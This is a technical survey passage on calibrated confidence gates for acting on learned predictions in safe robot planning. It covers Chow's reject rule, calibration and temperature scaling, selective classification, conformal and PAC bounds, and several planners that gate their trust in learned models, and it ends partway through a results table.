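# Calibrated confidence as a gate for acting on learned predictions in safe planning

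## What a confidence gate is, and what was known about confidence by 2019

A confidence gate is a rule that lets an automated system act on a prediction only if the system's confidence in that prediction passes a threshold. Otherwise, the system uses a fallback, such as braking, calling a slower and more accurate model, or asking a person. Such rules date back to the machines that read business documents in the 1950s, and researchers have since built them into image classifiers, robots and language models. A gate can fail if the system is overconfident. For example, a network that reports 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time will pass nearly any threshold. Much of the work on gates therefore deals with calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, and with ways to establish it from a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out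 of training.

### The parts of a gate and its two errors

Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, study a robot with a camera that must repeatedly decide whether to move forward. This system has all the parts of a gate. The predictor is a neural network that uses the camera image to estimate whether the next step is safe. The score is the network's output, an estimated probability of danger. The threshold is a fixed limit on the score, and the fallback is to stop. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict further ahead, using a network that takes the latest frames from a racing car's camera and outputs the probability that the car will stay on the track for a set number of future frames.

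Such a gate can fail by letting the robot drive into danger (a miss) or by stopping it when the way is clear (a needless refusal). If 50 of 1,000 moments are unsafe and the robot drives on in 2 of them, the miss rate is 4%. If it also stops in 95 of the 950 safe moments, the refusal rate is 10%. Raising the required confidence lowers the miss rate and raises the refusal rate, until the robot never moves and the rates are 0% and 100%.

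Of the 857 moments in which the robot drove on, 2 went badly, or 0.23%. This is much lower than the miss rate of 4% because nearly all of those moments were safe, while the miss rate counts only dangerous ones. Guarantees in this field sometimes bound the share of accepted cases that go wrong and sometimes the share of dangerous cases that get through, and a bound on one can imply very little about the other.

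### Chow's reject rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where the threshold should sit. Chow was then at the Burroughs Corporation, and the problem was to read numerals printed in magnetic ink when the print had deteriorated. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, put a cost on every outcome and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost. In the simplest version there are only three costs: w_c for a correct reading, w_e for an error and w_r for a rejection, which sends the character to a rescan or a human inspector. Let m be the probability of the most likely character, given the measurements. Acting on that reading has an expected cost of m·w_c + (1 − m)·w_e, while rejecting costs w_r whatever the character is. Acting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

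1 − m ≤ (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c).

The right-hand side is the rejection threshold, t. It is the penalty for refusing to answer, on a scale where the penalty is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error.

Suppose the robot's loss is 100 for continuing into danger, 1 for stopping, and 0 for continuing safely. Then t = (1 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 0.01, so the robot should continue only if the probability of danger is below 1%. At 3%, the path is very probably clear, but the robot should still stop, because the expected loss from continuing is 3% of 100, or 3, while the loss from stopping is 1. Chow's machine could act on a confident reading of either class, but the robot stops whether it confidently predicts "unsafe" or refuses to classify, so only one boundary matters.

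Thirteen years later, at IBM, Chow worked out what the rule implies. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) shows that the overall error rate can never exceed t, since no accepted case has an error probability above t. It also shows that when the threshold is lowered slightly, the number of errors removed is about t times the number of added refusals. Near a threshold of 1%, another hundred refusals remove about one error, so the last errors take the most refusals to remove. In one of Chow's examples, two classes are equally common, and measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one class and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the other. A machine that always answers is wrong in 1/8 of all cases, all of them in the overlap between 0.5 and 1. To remove those errors it has to refuse the whole overlap, which is 3/8 of all cases, so it gives up two correct answers for every error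 it avoids. These needless refusals come from the overlap itself, and no threshold could avoid them while still removing the errors.

The same paper has a stranger result. If R(t) is the share of cases rejected at threshold t, the error rate is

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s),

so that an operator could compute the error rate from the reject counts alone, without anyone checking a label. This works only if the machine's probabilities are the true ones. Chow saw that the dependence could serve as a test: if the measured tradeoff between errors and rejections departs from the computed one, the assumed probabilities are wrong.

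*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections. They proposed a separate threshold for each class.

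### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Suppose that in some type of scene, such as a corridor that ends in a glass door, the robot's network outputs a danger of 0.5% when the true figure is 5%. The gate lets the robot drive on, because 0.5% is below the 1% threshold. Over 1,000 such moments, the designer expects 5 collisions and a loss of 500, but the robot has 50 collisions and a loss of 5,000. Stopping every time would have meant a loss of 1,000. If the network instead outputs 5% when the true figure is 0.5%, the robot stops every time, for a loss of 1,000 rather than the 500 expected from driving on. The same tenfold error therefore adds eight times as much loss when the network underestimates the danger (4,000) as when it overestimates it (500).

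Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. With a threshold of 1%, if the network outputs 0.1% and the truth is 0.8%, the robot correctly drives on despite the error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) builds a method on this observation. A designer who knows in advance the losses that set the threshold can therefore use a score that is accurate around 1% and rough elsewhere. Few designers know those losses that well or expect them to stay fixed, so they usually want a score that is accurate everywhere.

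That demand is calibration. Write ŷ for the predicted class, p̂ for the stated confidence in it, and y for the truth. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if

P(y = ŷ | p̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Of all predictions with a stated confidence of 90%, in other words, 90% are correct. The standard measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n test predictions by confidence into M bins B₁, …, B_M, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average stated confidence there, and takes the weighted mean of the gaps:

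ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Because ECE is an average, it can hide the cases that matter most to a gate. If 2% of the robot's moments are like the glass door, with a stated danger of 0.5% and a true danger of 5%, and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.02 × 0.045 = 0.0009. That is less than a tenth of a percent, which would usually be considered excellent. Maximum calibration error, a measure for high-risk uses, is the largest gap in any bin. It would reveal the error at the glass door if moments like that had a bin to themselves.

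A calibrated score may still not distinguish one case from another. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a set of pictures, half of dogs and half of cats, and a model that outputs 50% for every picture. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling dogs from cats. Similarly, if 3% of the robot's moments are dangerous and the network outputs 3% every time, its calibration error is zero. But the gate then treats every moment the same way, always stopping the robot if the limit is 1% and never stopping it if the limit is 5%.

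A gate also needs a score that ranks riskier cases above safer ones. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) considered three ways to formulate the design problem. The designer can assign a loss to each refusal, as Chow did, cap the error among accepted cases and accept as many as possible, or fix the share to be accepted and minimise the error. They proved that the same form of rule solves all three. The rule accepts cases whose true expected loss is below a cut-off, refuses those above it and, if necessary, uses a weighted coin toss for those exactly on it. Any score that puts cases in the same order as their true expected loss is enough to build this rule.

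The order of the scores does not determine the cut-off, though. Chow's cut-off, t, makes sense only if the scores are true probabilities. The designer can therefore calibrate the scores and then apply Chow's formula, or leave them unchanged and use labelled cases to choose a cut-off. Researchers had pursued both approaches by 2019.

### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In the mid-2000s, neural networks were known for producing well-calibrated probabilities, at least on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deeper networks of the following decade were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an older five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy,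 and its ECE was 16.5%. On most of the image and text datasets in the study, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

Greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a training technique) and lighter regularisation were all associated with worse calibration, although Guo and colleagues did not claim that they caused it. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing its confidences towards 100%. In one training run, the network's probabilities got worse as it overfitted the loss, even though its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

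The repair that worked best was also the simplest. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the vector of logits z into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T first:

p̂ = maxₖ softmax(z/T)ₖ.

The designer chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the labels in the calibration set. A T above 1 lowers every confidence without changing the predicted class. For instance, a T of about 1.8 turns the robot's 0.5% into the true 5%. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on the 110-layer network, and from 6.3% to 2.0% on a 161-layer network for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A far more flexible correction, with a full matrix of parameters in place of T, overfitted the calibration set and raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%.

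With two classes, dividing by T keeps all cases in the same order, so temperature scaling does not improve a gate's ability to separate safe moments from unsafe ones. It does change which moments fall under the 1% line. Because the same T applies to every case, temperature scaling cannot correct the network's confidence about the glass door without also shifting its confidence in every scene where the network was right.

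Temperature scaling has held up better than the claim that modern networks are overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image models and found the newest among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters of earlier vision networks. These models kept their advantage after temperature scaling, and their calibration worsened less under distribution shift, when the cases met in use differ from those in the calibration set. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report that more recent models such as ConvNeXt are underconfident on familiar images, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence suggests. ConvNeXt had an ECE of 9.4% on ImageNet, against 3.8% for an older and less accurate vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's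 ECE to 1.6%.

ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but they affect a gate differently, because overconfidence causes misses and underconfidence causes needless refusals. On familiar data, recalibrating an underconfident network reduces those refusals. But shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and recalibration removes the margin by which an underconfident network's confidence could rise before it became overconfident. This plausibly explains what Hekler and colleagues found when they corrupted the test images. At the two most severe levels, temperature scaling made the ECE of one recent model, EVA, 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points worse than no correction.

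It is hard to say how far any of this applies to a particular robot. On the four medical datasets that Hekler and colleagues added, convolutional networks were better calibrated, regardless of their generation. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new scanner or a new hospital population. Those fine-tuned from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Mixing a few unrelated images into the calibration set improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar data, so a designer has to decide which kind of data to prioritize when calibrating the gate.

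### Binning, and what held-out data can verify

Temperature scaling gives no guarantee of how good the corrected probabilities are. Histogram binning, an older method, comes closer to giving one. The designer divides the range of scores into bins, sorts the calibration set into them, and replaces every score in a bin with the frequency observed there. Suppose the network put the danger between 0 and 1% for 2,000 calibration moments, and 60 of them turned out to be dangerous. From then on, the robot's network outputs 3% for any score in that bin, and the gate stays shut. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error. However, it loses resolution, because all cases in a bin get the same probability, and it needs a lot of data, because every bin needs enough examples of its own.

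Kumar and colleagues pointed out another advantage of binning, which is that it makes calibration error easier to measure. Measuring the error requires knowing how often the event happens when the model outputs a particular value. If the model has only ten possible outputs, each comes up many times in a test set and the frequencies are easy to count. If the outputs are continuous, as they are after temperature scaling, a value such as 0.04713 comes up once or never, so its frequency can't be estimated without assuming that neighbouring values behave alike, and no data can confirm that assumption.

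The usual workaround is to bin the continuous outputs for evaluation, as the ECE formula does. But errors inside a bin can cancel. If the stated danger in a bin is always close to 5% while the true danger alternates between 0 and 10% from one value to the next, the bin's average is right but every prediction in it is wrong by about five points. Kumar and colleagues proved that binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raises it. They also proved that for any choice of bins, there is a distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

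Measuring with too few bins also understates calibration error on real data. "Verified Uncertainty Calibration" recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with a scaling method and measured its error on 25,000 held-out images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, and at least twice that with finer bins. The low figures reported for temperature scaling are therefore best read as lower limits, apart from sampling noise.

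Their own method first fits a smooth correction function, then bins its values. It splits the calibration data into three parts. The first is used to fit the function, the second to set the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of cases, and the third to compute the function's average in each bin, which becomes the output. This average is more precise than an average of the raw labels because the fitted values in a bin vary less. To reach a calibration error of ε with B output levels, histogram binning needs a number of examples proportional to B/ε², while their method needs a number proportional to 1/ε² + B. With 100 levels and an error of 0.01, histogram binning needs a million examples and their method about ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. On ImageNet, with 100 bins, their method had a fifth of the error of histogram binning.

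The resulting guarantee covers the error averaged over all predictions. This average is still the wrong quantity for a gate, as the glass door example shows. In 2020, Park and colleagues took the next step by putting an interval around the frequency in each bin.

### Setting the threshold from held-out errors

The other approach uses only the order of the confidence scores, not their scale. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a trained classifier and any confidence score that ranks its predictions. The user sets a tolerated risk ξ, here the highest acceptable error rate among accepted cases, and a failure probability δ, the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to an error rate above ξ. The algorithm then looks for a threshold that accepts as many cases as possible within those limits.

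It begins by sorting the m calibration examples by confidence and trying a threshold in the middle. Suppose n examples pass it and k of those are errors. The observed rate k/n could be low by luck, so the algorithm computes an upper bound b from the binomial distribution, by solving

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′.

If the true error rate were b, a count of k errors or fewer would occur only with probability δ′. The algorithm loosens the threshold when b is below ξ and tightens it otherwise, halving the remaining range each time, so the search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps. Because the bound could fail at any step, δ′ is δ divided by the number of steps. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, all the bounds then hold together, including the final one. The proof makes no assumptions about the network or the score, but it does require the calibration examples and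 future cases to be independent draws from the same distribution.

Under this bound, certifying a small risk takes many examples. For a single threshold fixed in advance and δ set to 5%, certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 accepted examples without an error, and certifying one below 0.1% takes 2,995. With the search over 5,000 examples and the stricter δ of 0.1% that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, certifying an error rate below 1% takes 943 accepted examples without an error.

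They tested the algorithm on image classifiers, using the largest softmax output as the score. In the table, "top-5" means that an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the five with the largest softmax outputs.

| Task and network | Tolerated risk | Share of cases accepted | Error on accepted test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
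| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

In all 38 reported settings, the test error stayed below the computed bound. As the third column shows, the gate refuses at least three quarters of all cases on the harder tasks to keep the error under 2%. Most of the refused answers would have been correct. A better confidence score lowers the error at the same acceptance rate. On ImageNet, with 60% of the cases accepted, the error was 10% with the plain softmax output and more than 20% with a more elaborate score, based on the variation among repeated runs with parts of the network switched off at random.

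The promise limits the average risk over accepted cases, so it is weaker than Chow's rule, which refuses every case with a risk above 1%. A gate that keeps the average at 1% can accept riskier cases if very safe ones offset them, and Franc and colleagues confirm that the best such gate has its cut-off at or above the tolerated risk. The promise protects even less when danger is rare. If only 1% of the robot's moments are unsafe, a gate that never stops the robot meets the 1% average even though its miss rate is 100%.

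Conformal prediction can bound the miss rate itself. It sets a threshold by ranking held-out scores, and it is valid if new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Given n held-out scores and a tolerated miss rate α, the threshold is the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the lowest. For the robot, the held-out scores could be the network's confidence that the way was clear in each of 99 moments that were truly unsafe. With α = 5%, the rank is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the robot continues only if its confidence is higher than the 95th lowest score.

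The reason is that if the next unsafe moment and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 95th old score only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%, or less if there are ties. This argument assumes nothing about the network, and a bad score causes more refusals but not more misses. Eighteen unsafe examples are too few, because the rule then requires the 19th score, which does not exist, and the robot must stay where it is.

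That 5% is an average over two draws, the new case and the calibration set. A designer who collected 99 fresh unsafe moments every time the robot moved would see a miss rate of 5%, but real designers calibrate once and reuse that set. The true miss rate for one particular set of 99 may be higher or lower. When the scores have no ties, the distribution of that rate across calibration sets is known exactly, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. About 44% of calibration sets give a miss rate above 5%, and nearly one in ten gives a rate above 8%.

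A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set separately, instead of averaging over it. It states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the bound holds for the gate the designer actually has. Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem has this form. Suppose the robot's designer requires a miss rate of at most 5% for at least 95% of all calibration sets. The binomial calculation then moves the threshold from the 95th score to the 98th, and the gate needlessly refuses every safe moment with a confidence between those two. More data shrink this difference relative to the number of examples, but each unsafe example is a recorded moment in which the robot would have come to harm. With 999 of them, the averaged guarantee uses the 950th score and the PAC guarantee uses the 961st.

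## 2017 to 2021: planners that check how far to trust a learned model

Chow's rule and its successors apply to one prediction at a time, but a planner relies on many in a row. It uses a model of how the world responds to each action to try out sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence with the best predicted result. This search makes model errors more harmful than their average size suggests, because the plans that look best are often those whose results the model overestimates. For example, if a model of a rope leaves out snagging, the planner will drag the rope past a hook whenever that is the shortest way.

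Between 2017 and 2021, several groups of roboticists built planners that could check how far to trust a learned model while using it. The checks were based on how well the model had predicted a person's last few steps, how familiar the camera image was, where the model had failed before, and how far away the nearest training example was.

### Confidence in a model of human motion

A robot that shares a room with people has to predict where they will walk, but no model covers everything a person might do. A few seconds of walking provide too little data to retrain the model. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore kept the model and had the robot estimate how far to trust it at each moment.

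Their example is a small quadcopter crossing a room while a person walks to a known goal. Let Q(x, u) be minus the distance the person would walk in total by taking step u from position x and then going straight to the goal. The model gives each step the probability

P(u | x; β) = exp(β·Q(x, u)) / Σᵥ exp(β·Q(x, v)),

where the sum runs over all possible steps v. Earlier work called β the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and at a high β the person nearly always takes the shortest way. Fisac and colleagues read β as confidence in the model instead. A person who walks around a coffee spill is perfectly rational, but a model that lacks the spill predicts their path badly.

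The robot holds a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β. After every observed step it applies Bayes' rule:

b′(β) = P(u | x; β)·b(β) / Σ_γ P(u | x; γ)·b(γ),

where γ runs over the same ten values. Between observations it also moves these probabilities slightly towards equality, so that recent steps count for more than old ones.

A simplified example shows how quickly the predictions widen. In it, β is either 0.05 or 10, and the person takes one-metre steps ahead, left, right or back. Far from the goal, a step to the side adds about one metre to the walk and a step back adds two. With β = 10, the step ahead has a probability of 99.99%, while with β = 0.05 all four steps have probabilities between 24% and 26%. If the robot starts out 99% sure that β is 10 and the person steps left, its confidence in that value drops to 1.8%, because the step is about 5,500 times more likely when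 β is 0.05. The predicted probability of another step to the left rises from 0.25% to 25%. Confidence returns more slowly, and even without the drift towards equality, the person must take seven steps towards the goal before the robot is again 99% sure that β is 10.

As its gate, the planner rejects any point on a candidate path where the resulting predictions put the probability of a collision above 1%. It then looks for another path, often a wider detour. In the reduced case, the quadcopter may fly through the space to the person's left before the sidestep but not after it. To compute the risk at a given moment, the planner adds up the probabilities of all the positions in which the person could touch the quadcopter, allowing for the furthest the quadcopter can stray from its planned path. Fisac and colleagues prove that this sum is an upper bound on the collision probability at that moment,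 provided the predicted probabilities are correct.

The planner estimates the risk of a whole path as the highest risk at any single moment, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. If a path has 20 moments with a risk of 1% each, its total risk can be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how much the dangerous cases overlap. They argue that the estimate is acceptable because the robot replans continually and can change course when the estimated risk rises.

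They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. When the person walked straight to a known goal, the adaptive robot did about as well as robots with confidence β fixed low (0.05) or high (10). When a coffee spill the robots didn't know about was in the way, the adaptive robot stayed farther from the person than either fixed robot and reached its own goal sooner. The wide predictions of the low-confidence robot therefore weren't enough on their own to keep it farther away. When the person headed for an unknown goal, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

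The weak point is the prior, meaning everything the robot assumes before it sees the person move. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, by the same group (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues), describes the danger as a plan that appears safe because the model gave the person's actual movement too little probability. Lowering β only partly solves this. At β = 0 the model describes someone who picks every step at random and is typically about 3 metres from the start after nine one-metre steps. A person walking purposefully to a place missing from the model would be 9 metres away. Sixteen walks in a setting are also far too few to test a 1% limit, since the binomial bound from selective classification requires 299 cases without a failure. Later planners replaced the model's own probabilities with conformal regions, sized from held-out prediction errors.

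### Unfamiliar images

A robot can also check whether its current situation resembles its training data. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) applies this check to a robot that navigates by camera with a deep neural network. A second network, an autoencoder, learns from the training images to compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code, so it tends to rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. If it rebuilds an image badly, the robot treats the image as novel, stops relying on the navigation network and reverts to a safe prior behaviour, much as later shields switch to a backup policy.

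Richter and Roy chose this signal because the usual uncertainty estimates, such as disagreement among several networks, can be inaccurate on inputs very unlike the training data. Their robot drove 50% faster than the safe baseline in familiar types of environment. In new types, it fell back on the prior behaviour and collected images for further training, so that these environments could become familiar.

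No proof supports this gate, and its score isn't a probability. A designer could set the threshold so that only 1% of held-out familiar images exceed it, which would limit how often the robot slows down needlessly in familiar places. But this wouldn't limit how often the gate misses danger in images that look familiar. For example, an image of a glass door at the end of an ordinary corridor may be easy to reconstruct, and the robot could still hit the door.

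The score also raises false alarms. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings and then placed in one with black ceilings. Every image is novel, although the colour of the ceiling does not affect the risk of collision. In the paper's experiments, thresholding the reconstruction error gave a poor tradeoff between the time a robot could drive itself and the share of impending crashes it avoided.

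Their alternative measures uncertainty about the collision instead of the image. It encodes the unfamiliar image, draws several samples from the code, and decodes each into an image like those in the training set. A collision predictor is then run on each decoded image. If the images differ only in the ceiling, the predictions agree and the robot drives on, but if only some show an obstacle ahead, the predictions disagree and a cautious planner slows down. This improved the tradeoff for four standard kinds of neural network predictor, in simulation and on data from a remote-control car. The method assumes that the encoder still identifies the layout of the scene correctly in an image unlike any it was trained on. McAllister and colleagues offered no guarantee for realistic unfamiliar inputs and knew of no method that had one.

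### Learning where a simple model fails

A robot that carries out its plans and compares the results with its predictions can learn directly where its model goes wrong, instead of relying on novelty as an indirect sign of error. *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning* (McConachie, Power and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to a robot that moves a rope with two grippers. Simulating the whole rope during planning can take too long, so the planner represents it as an elastic band along the shortest path through the rope between the grippers. The band shows when the grippers are too far apart, but it leaves out the slack, which can catch on a hook.

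To find out where the band's predictions are unreliable, they ran the planner without any gate, executed its plans in a physics simulator, and compared each predicted band with the actual one. They labelled a transition (a state and an action taken there) as reliable if the two bands were close both before and after the action. All other transitions counted as unreliable, including those that began after the prediction was already wrong. The 4,190 plans produced 562,177 labelled transitions, 32% of them unreliable. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from a three-dimensional grid showing the surroundings and the band before and after the action. It was 91% accurate on held-out transitions.

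The planner builds its plans by growing a tree of reachable states from random samples, a method known as RRT. It adds every transition that the classifier marks as reliable, and adds an unreliable one with probability

exp(−k·p),

where p is the classifier's held-out accuracy and k is a constant set by hand. With k = 10 and p = 0.91, about one unreliable transition in 9,000 gets through. McConachie and colleagues left this gap on purpose. With a strict gate, the classifier sometimes rejected every move from the starting position and the planner found nothing. The small probability also preserves a known property of RRT planners, which is that the chance of finding an existing plan approaches 100% as the search continues. That property concerns plans under the simplified model, and there is no proof that such a plan will work on the real rope.

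The table gives successes in 30 trials per scene, and the average planning time before smoothing.

| Scene | Successes without classifier | Successes with classifier | Planning time without and with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hook, short rope | 18 | 30 | 0.6 and 14.6 |
| Simple hook, regular rope | 20 | 29 | 3.7 and 17.3 |
| Simple hook, long rope | 23 | 29 | 6.8 and 51.9 |
| Simple hook, very long rope | 18 | 27 | 12.4 and 15.4 |
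| Several hooks | 9 | 13 | 11.5 and 44.1 |
| Complex hook | 0 | 20 | 3.7 and 28.7 |
| Engine assembly | 1 | 10 | 4.8 and 2.0 |

The classifier raised the number of successes from 89 to 158 out of 210. All the training data came from the simple hook with the regular rope. The gain was almost as large with other rope lengths, but the gated planner still failed in 47 of 90 trials in the three scenes with new obstacles. Its errors did little harm here because the controller stops when the rope stretches too far. A robot whose errors are detected only when it hits someone couldn't collect its labels this way.

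The 91% figure combines needless refusals with missed failures, so it doesn't show how often accepted transitions fail. That rate matters because a plan succeeds only if all its transitions do. If 2% of accepted transitions fail independently, a plan of 50 transitions succeeds only 36% of the time. The classifier also learned from plans made without it, but in use the planner searches among the transitions it accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. McConachie and colleagues found that a more accurate classifier did not always lead to better planning. They also noticed that their cautious labels steered the planner away from contact with objects, which many rope tasks require.

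Mitrano, McConachie and Berenson studied the question for deformable objects in *Learning where to trust unreliable models in an unstructured world for deformable object manipulation* (2021). In *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (2024), LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer replaced the reliable-or-unreliable label with an estimate of the size of the model's error. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to each estimate, predicts the error for every state and action. The planner uses a transition only if the estimate plus two standard deviations stays below a fixed tolerance, which corresponds to a confidence of about 98%. The robot also chooses which trajectories to try next, so that it learns about the regions its tasks require. On a real plant-watering task, performance improved by roughly 80% after four trajectories.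 The 98% figure depends on the Gaussian process describing the errors correctly, and no bound from held-out data supports it.

### A trusted region around the training data

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, wanted a proof about the real system. They began with the observation that a model is usually accurate near its training examples, and asked how quickly the error can grow with distance. Write z for a state and action together, f(z) for the true next state and g(z) for the predicted one. A Lipschitz constant L of the error f − g is a limit on how steeply it can change: between any two points, it changes by at most L times the distance. For a new point z and a training example z₀, it follows that

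‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ L·‖z − z₀‖ + ‖f(z₀) − g(z₀)‖.

Over a whole region, the error is therefore at most

ε = L·b + e,

where b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training example and e is the largest error on the training examples. In a one-dimensional illustration with L = 0.19, b = 0.36 and e = 0.12, the prediction is off by at most about 0.19 anywhere in the region.

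The trusted region consists of balls of radius r around the training examples. When L is below 1 and r is large enough, the planner accepts a transition only if a training example lies within r − ε of it, so that an error of ε cannot carry the robot out of the region. It also checks that the robot's controls are strong enough to steer back to the plan in one step. If a transition fails either check, the planner tries another. If every transition passes both, the robot never strays more than ε from its plan, so it can't collide if every obstacle is more than ε from the plan. In a two-dimensional test, the largest deviation from the plan averaged 0.10 with these steering corrections and 12.8 without them.

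The guarantee depends on L, which can't be known with certainty from a finite sample. Knuth and colleagues drew batches of random pairs of points, recorded the steepest slope in each batch, and fitted a distribution for maxima that has an upper limit. Their estimate of L is the fitted limit plus a margin, chosen so that the estimate is at least as large as the true constant with probability ρ. The method needs three such constants, so with independent samples the whole guarantee holds with probability ρ³. They used ρ = 0.975, which gives 92.7%. This resembles a PAC guarantee, because the remaining 7.3% is the chance that at least one estimate is too low, and if none is, every later plan is safe. But ρ is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches.

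The bounds held in the experiments. A simulated quadcopter whose model was trained on 9 million examples had an ε of 0.134 and strayed from its plans by about 0.01 at most. It flew 500 different plans around obstacles without a collision, but it couldn't follow an ungated planner's plans and crashed. A simulated seven-joint arm completed 20 plans around a table without a collision, though its largest deviation, 0.107, was close to the bound of 0.111. Planning for the arm in a scene without obstacles took 1.6 seconds with the checks and 0.2 seconds without them. Knuth and colleagues suspect that the ungated planner was faster because it exploited the model's errors outside the trusted region.

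The estimated constant is still a weak basis for a safety proof. In the scene without obstacles, the estimate for the arm used 275 samples from a space of 14 dimensions, seven for the joint angles and seven for the commands. If the error changes steeply in only a thousandth of that space, there is a 76% chance that all 275 samples miss that region. Contact with an object can cause such a change. The fit passed a standard statistical test, but this means only that the sampled slopes did not contradict the assumed distribution. The method also requires a system without randomness and with at least as many controls as state variables. This excludes an ordinary car, which has three state variables (two coordinates and a heading) but only two controls (steering and speed).

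### Confidence that sets how far to search

*HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025), a more recent driving planner, uses calibrated confidence to save time. It decides whether a self-driving car should accelerate, brake or hold its speed while pedestrians, some hidden behind parked cars, cross the road. The planner builds a tree of possible futures. At each node it has an upper and a lower estimate of the total reward to come, which is high for reaching the goal quickly and very low for a collision. It stops searching below a node once the two estimates are close.

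The upper estimate, U, comes from a neural network trained to evaluate traffic situations. The lower one combines U with a pessimistic hand-written estimate, L₀:

L = (1 − φ)·L₀ + φ·U,

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the network's confidence. The gap between U and L is then (1 − φ)·(U − L₀), so a confidence of 0.9 shrinks it to a tenth. When the network is confident, the planner accepts its evaluation after a shallow search. Otherwise the fallback is to search deeper.

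The network evaluates each situation ten times with random parts of itself switched off, and the spread of the results determines φ. To calibrate that spread, Pfaffmann and colleagues set aside a quarter of the scenes, measured the network's errors on them as multiples of the estimated spread, and used these ratios to correct the estimates. They prove nothing about collisions. Once φ enters the formula, L is no longer a true lower bound, so a confident but wrong prediction can end the search before the planner finds the crash.

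HyPlan was evaluated on a simulated benchmark with about 23,000 scenes in nine types of situation, drawn from a study of real accidents in Germany. Half of the scenes were used for testing.

| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal (s) | Computing time per decision (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOTp, search without a learned evaluation | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 | 251 |
| LEADER, search guided by learning | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 | 267 |
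| HyLEAP, search guided by learning | 13.3% | 13.4% | 16.5 | 226 |
| NavPPO, learned policy without search | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 | 33 |
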